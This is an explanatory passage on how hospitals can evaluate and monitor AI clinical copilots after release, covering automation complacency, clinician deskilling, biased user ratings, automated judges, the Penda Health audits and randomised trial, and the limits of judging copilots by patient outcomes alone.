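Many AI scribes and record-search tools may fall outside medical device law. For these tools, the hospital could be the only party that makes a safety argument.

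### What short studies miss

During a pilot of a few weeks, clinicians are still getting to know the copilot, and automation complacency has had little time to set in. Even a moderate decline in vigilance matters. If a copilot makes an important error in 5 of every 1,000 summaries and doctors catch 80% of these errors, one per 1,000 summaries reaches a patient's record. If the catch rate later falls to 40%, three do, even though the copilot is as accurate as before. Hospitals can check for such a decline by repeating the planted-error simulation after six months with doctors who did not take part in the first one.

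Clinics may also fill the saved time with more appointments. Clinicians in the Wisconsin scribe trial saved about 20 minutes per day, which would be enough for one more. The doctor would then have another patient to treat and another draft to check, but a survey limited to documentation would still show an improvement. Workload surveys after release should therefore cover the whole day and record how many patients the clinician saw.

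Loss of skill is harder to study because it shows only when clinicians work without the AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

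Critics pointed out that the study was observational and that something other than the AI could have changed. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than the rate before its introduction. A change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain the falls both with and without AI, but loss of skill could explain the fall with AI only if it outweighed the AI's help.

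Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, perhaps because they had got used to waiting for it to mark something. That would be just as dangerous for the patient but easier to reverse. A better study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen times in different centres and keep the number of procedures steady.

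In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of physicians surveyed were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, though an unknown share of them were only mildly concerned. Concern was more pronounced among those with less than ten years in practice. These responses don't show whether skills have declined. A hospital could find out more about that by asking clinicians to work through a small set of cases without the copilot each year, starting before they first use it.

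Finally, the copilot may change after the study. Duke keeps a growing set of reference cases marked by experts, and Gao and colleagues describe running Scout on them again after a change of model or prompt. This can detect whether the copilot has got worse, but it can't show how clinicians respond if it has got better, and they may check it less. Evaluators should therefore repeat the user tests, at least on a small scale, when the model changes. They should also do so when the layout changes, because a new layout can affect checking even when the answers are identical.

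### Monitoring after release

The easiest way to monitor a copilot is to let users rate its answers, but few do, and the share of answers rated tends to fall as the tool spreads. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of its 815 answers (5.8%). After the hospital opened it to all physicians, nurses and students, 1,028 people used it over five months and left 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of answers. In Scout's pilot, users rated 277 of 6,641 interactions (4.2%).

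The few answers that users rate are unlikely to be typical. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad, and users rate 20% of the bad answers and 3% of the good ones. About a quarter of the ratings will be negative, although only 5% of the answers were bad. If busy users stop reporting bad answers, the ratings will improve even if the assistant hasn't changed.

A positive rating does not mean the answer was right. One physician at Saint-Luc gave a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had misreported an operation on the patient's eye muscles. The ratings did help identify problems, such as the assistant's lack of access to pathology reports. Users most often chose omission as the reason for a negative rating. The comments are therefore worth reading and acting on, but the rating percentages are a poor measure of safety.

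Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a sample of conversations and using a second AI model to look for unsafe answers. Duke tried the second idea on Scout. Its automated judge, GPT-4.1, flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported by the patient's record. Human reviewers found that 11 of the 17 were supported, and that the judge had not missed any unsupported claims. This is promising as a filter, because a reviewer would need to read 17 claims instead of 187. But the claims came from only five patients, and an error rate based on the judge alone would have been nearly three times the rate found by the human reviewers.

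Ratings and automated judges do not show whether clinicians accepted the AI's errors, so reviewers have to compare its advice with what the clinician finally wrote. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has published the most detailed audit of this kind. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which a clinical officer asked AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool, for feedback on the notes.

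The reviewers judged that the AI had made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%). The officers appeared to adopt it in 67 of these (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. AI Consult helped to remove a risk from the officer's original notes in a larger number of visits, 118. But there were safety concerns about the officers' notes in 547 visits, so about a fifth of the existing problems were corrected. Agweyu and colleagues call this an asymmetric adoption of harmful and beneficial advice.

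The asymmetry may be smaller than it looks. An officer and the AI can make the same mistake independently, as in the Spanish simulation, so some of the 67 harmful recommendations may have matched what the officer would have done anyway. An audit can reduce this problem by counting only advice that led to a change in the notes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that in an earlier audit, Penda staff reviewed 100 random cases soon after launching the tool and found no unsafe responses. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the same standard, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards, or the tool or its use had changed. A hospital that wants to follow a trend therefore needs to keep the same written criteria and, ideally, give reviewers some old cases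 mixed in with the new ones.

For the discharge-summary copilot, a monitoring plan could look like this.

| Signal | How to collect it | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | One question a month to a random tenth of users, with the number of patients they saw that day | The average returns to its level before the copilot |
| Edits and overrides | Logs, with clinical corrections counted separately from changes of style | Corrections fall by half, but reviewers find as many errors in the drafts as before |
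| Accepted errors | Review of 200 random signed summaries each quarter, plus extra ones involving high-risk drugs | Important errors exceed the rate in the pilot |
| Catch rate | A planted-error simulation every six months | The rate falls below the release threshold |
| Unassisted skill | A few cases without the copilot each year | Scores fall below each doctor's first set |
| Software | Reference cases, run weekly and after every announced update | Any important answer changes |

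Choosing the survey sample at random and following up with people who don't answer helps avoid hearing mainly from enthusiasts. A single question is enough to notice a change, which can then be investigated with the full form.

Clinicians may leave a draft unedited because it is correct or because they haven't read it, so the hospital should compare any fall in edits or overrides with the audit. Counts of drafts used can also be misleading. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, fewer than half of the replies that started from a draft kept much of its text, so the AI supplied a substantial part of only about a quarter of all replies.

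The quarterly audit also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 2.5% of signed summaries contain an important error, reviewers would find five in a sample of 200 on average, but could easily find anywhere from one to ten. A hospital should act at once on a single very serious error, but otherwise judge the trend over a year.

### Whether patients do better

Penda has also produced some of the best evidence on patients. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a later version of AI Consult, which checked officers' notes automatically. But reviewers judged errors from visit records, so if the AI prompted officers to write fuller notes, their care could have looked better in the records without changing much for the patient.

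Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) have since followed patients in a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
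|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The raw treatment failure rate is slightly lower for the officers without AI, while the adjusted odds ratio favours those with it. Because the trial randomised officers and not patients, some clinics supplied far more patients to one group. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the group without AI. The adjusted estimate, which accounts for differences between clinics and officers, is about 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

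The notes improved much more clearly than patients' outcomes did. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had AI, with odds about 70% higher for each. So a copilot can produce better records and more appropriate plans without a detectable benefit to patients two weeks later. Many of the patients probably had infections that would have cleared up under either plan.

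Agweyu and colleagues state in their abstract that the AI was safe, but they warn in their discussion that the lack of a difference in serious events does not show that the two ways of working are equally safe. They had not set a non-inferiority margin or safety threshold beforehand.

The trial's published results include no workload or confidence scores, so they cannot show whether either predicted patient outcomes. They do include some evidence on reliance. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert, its most serious warning, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of these, the officer followed the advice only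 partly or not at all, since only 195 of the 1,000 decisions were fully compliant. These patients may therefore have lost more of the AI's benefit through underreliance than through overreliance.

### Judging copilots on patient outcomes alone

Some people would conclude from the Penda trial that hospitals should measure whether patients do better instead of collecting data on workload, confidence and checking. This position is strong because clinicians' comfort and the quality of their notes matter to patients mainly through their effect on care, and the trial shows that better notes don't guarantee a measurable effect. A copilot that made work harder but prevented deaths would be worth having. Outcome data also reflect harm from causes that nobody thought to measure.

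Clinical AI is already used widely enough that there are many patients to study. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Anupam Jena, who led the research, says little is known about how such use affects patients.

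Serious outcomes are rare, so trials have to be very large to detect a change in them. If AI Consult really lowered treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need more than 21,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it, before allowing for similarities among patients seen by the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that hospital admissions and deaths would require over 100,000. Their trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results came out about a year later, when newer models were available.

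The chosen outcome can also miss benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, found a baby's heart defect with the help of AI Consult. Njeri heard an unusual sound through the stethoscope, referred the baby to a specialist, and said the child would otherwise have gone home. The defect might not have caused problems within 14 days, so the trial could have counted the visit as a success even if Njeri had missed it.

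An outcome trial that finds no benefit does not show why. The AI's advice may have been poor, the officers may have ignored good advice, or the patients may have been likely to recover anyway. Each explanation calls for a different response, and Penda can choose between these explanations only because its researchers also recorded the advice and how the officers responded. If ignored alerts are the main problem, a more accurate model would probably achieve little until officers act on more of its warnings.

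A claim that a copilot improves patients' health should therefore be based on patient outcomes. A hospital that must decide within a month whether to use one cannot wait for those outcomes. It can reasonably rely on assisted accuracy and tests with planted errors, provided it keeps following its patients afterwards. Hospitals that use the same copilot could pool their records, since no single hospital has enough patients to measure the effect on outcomes.
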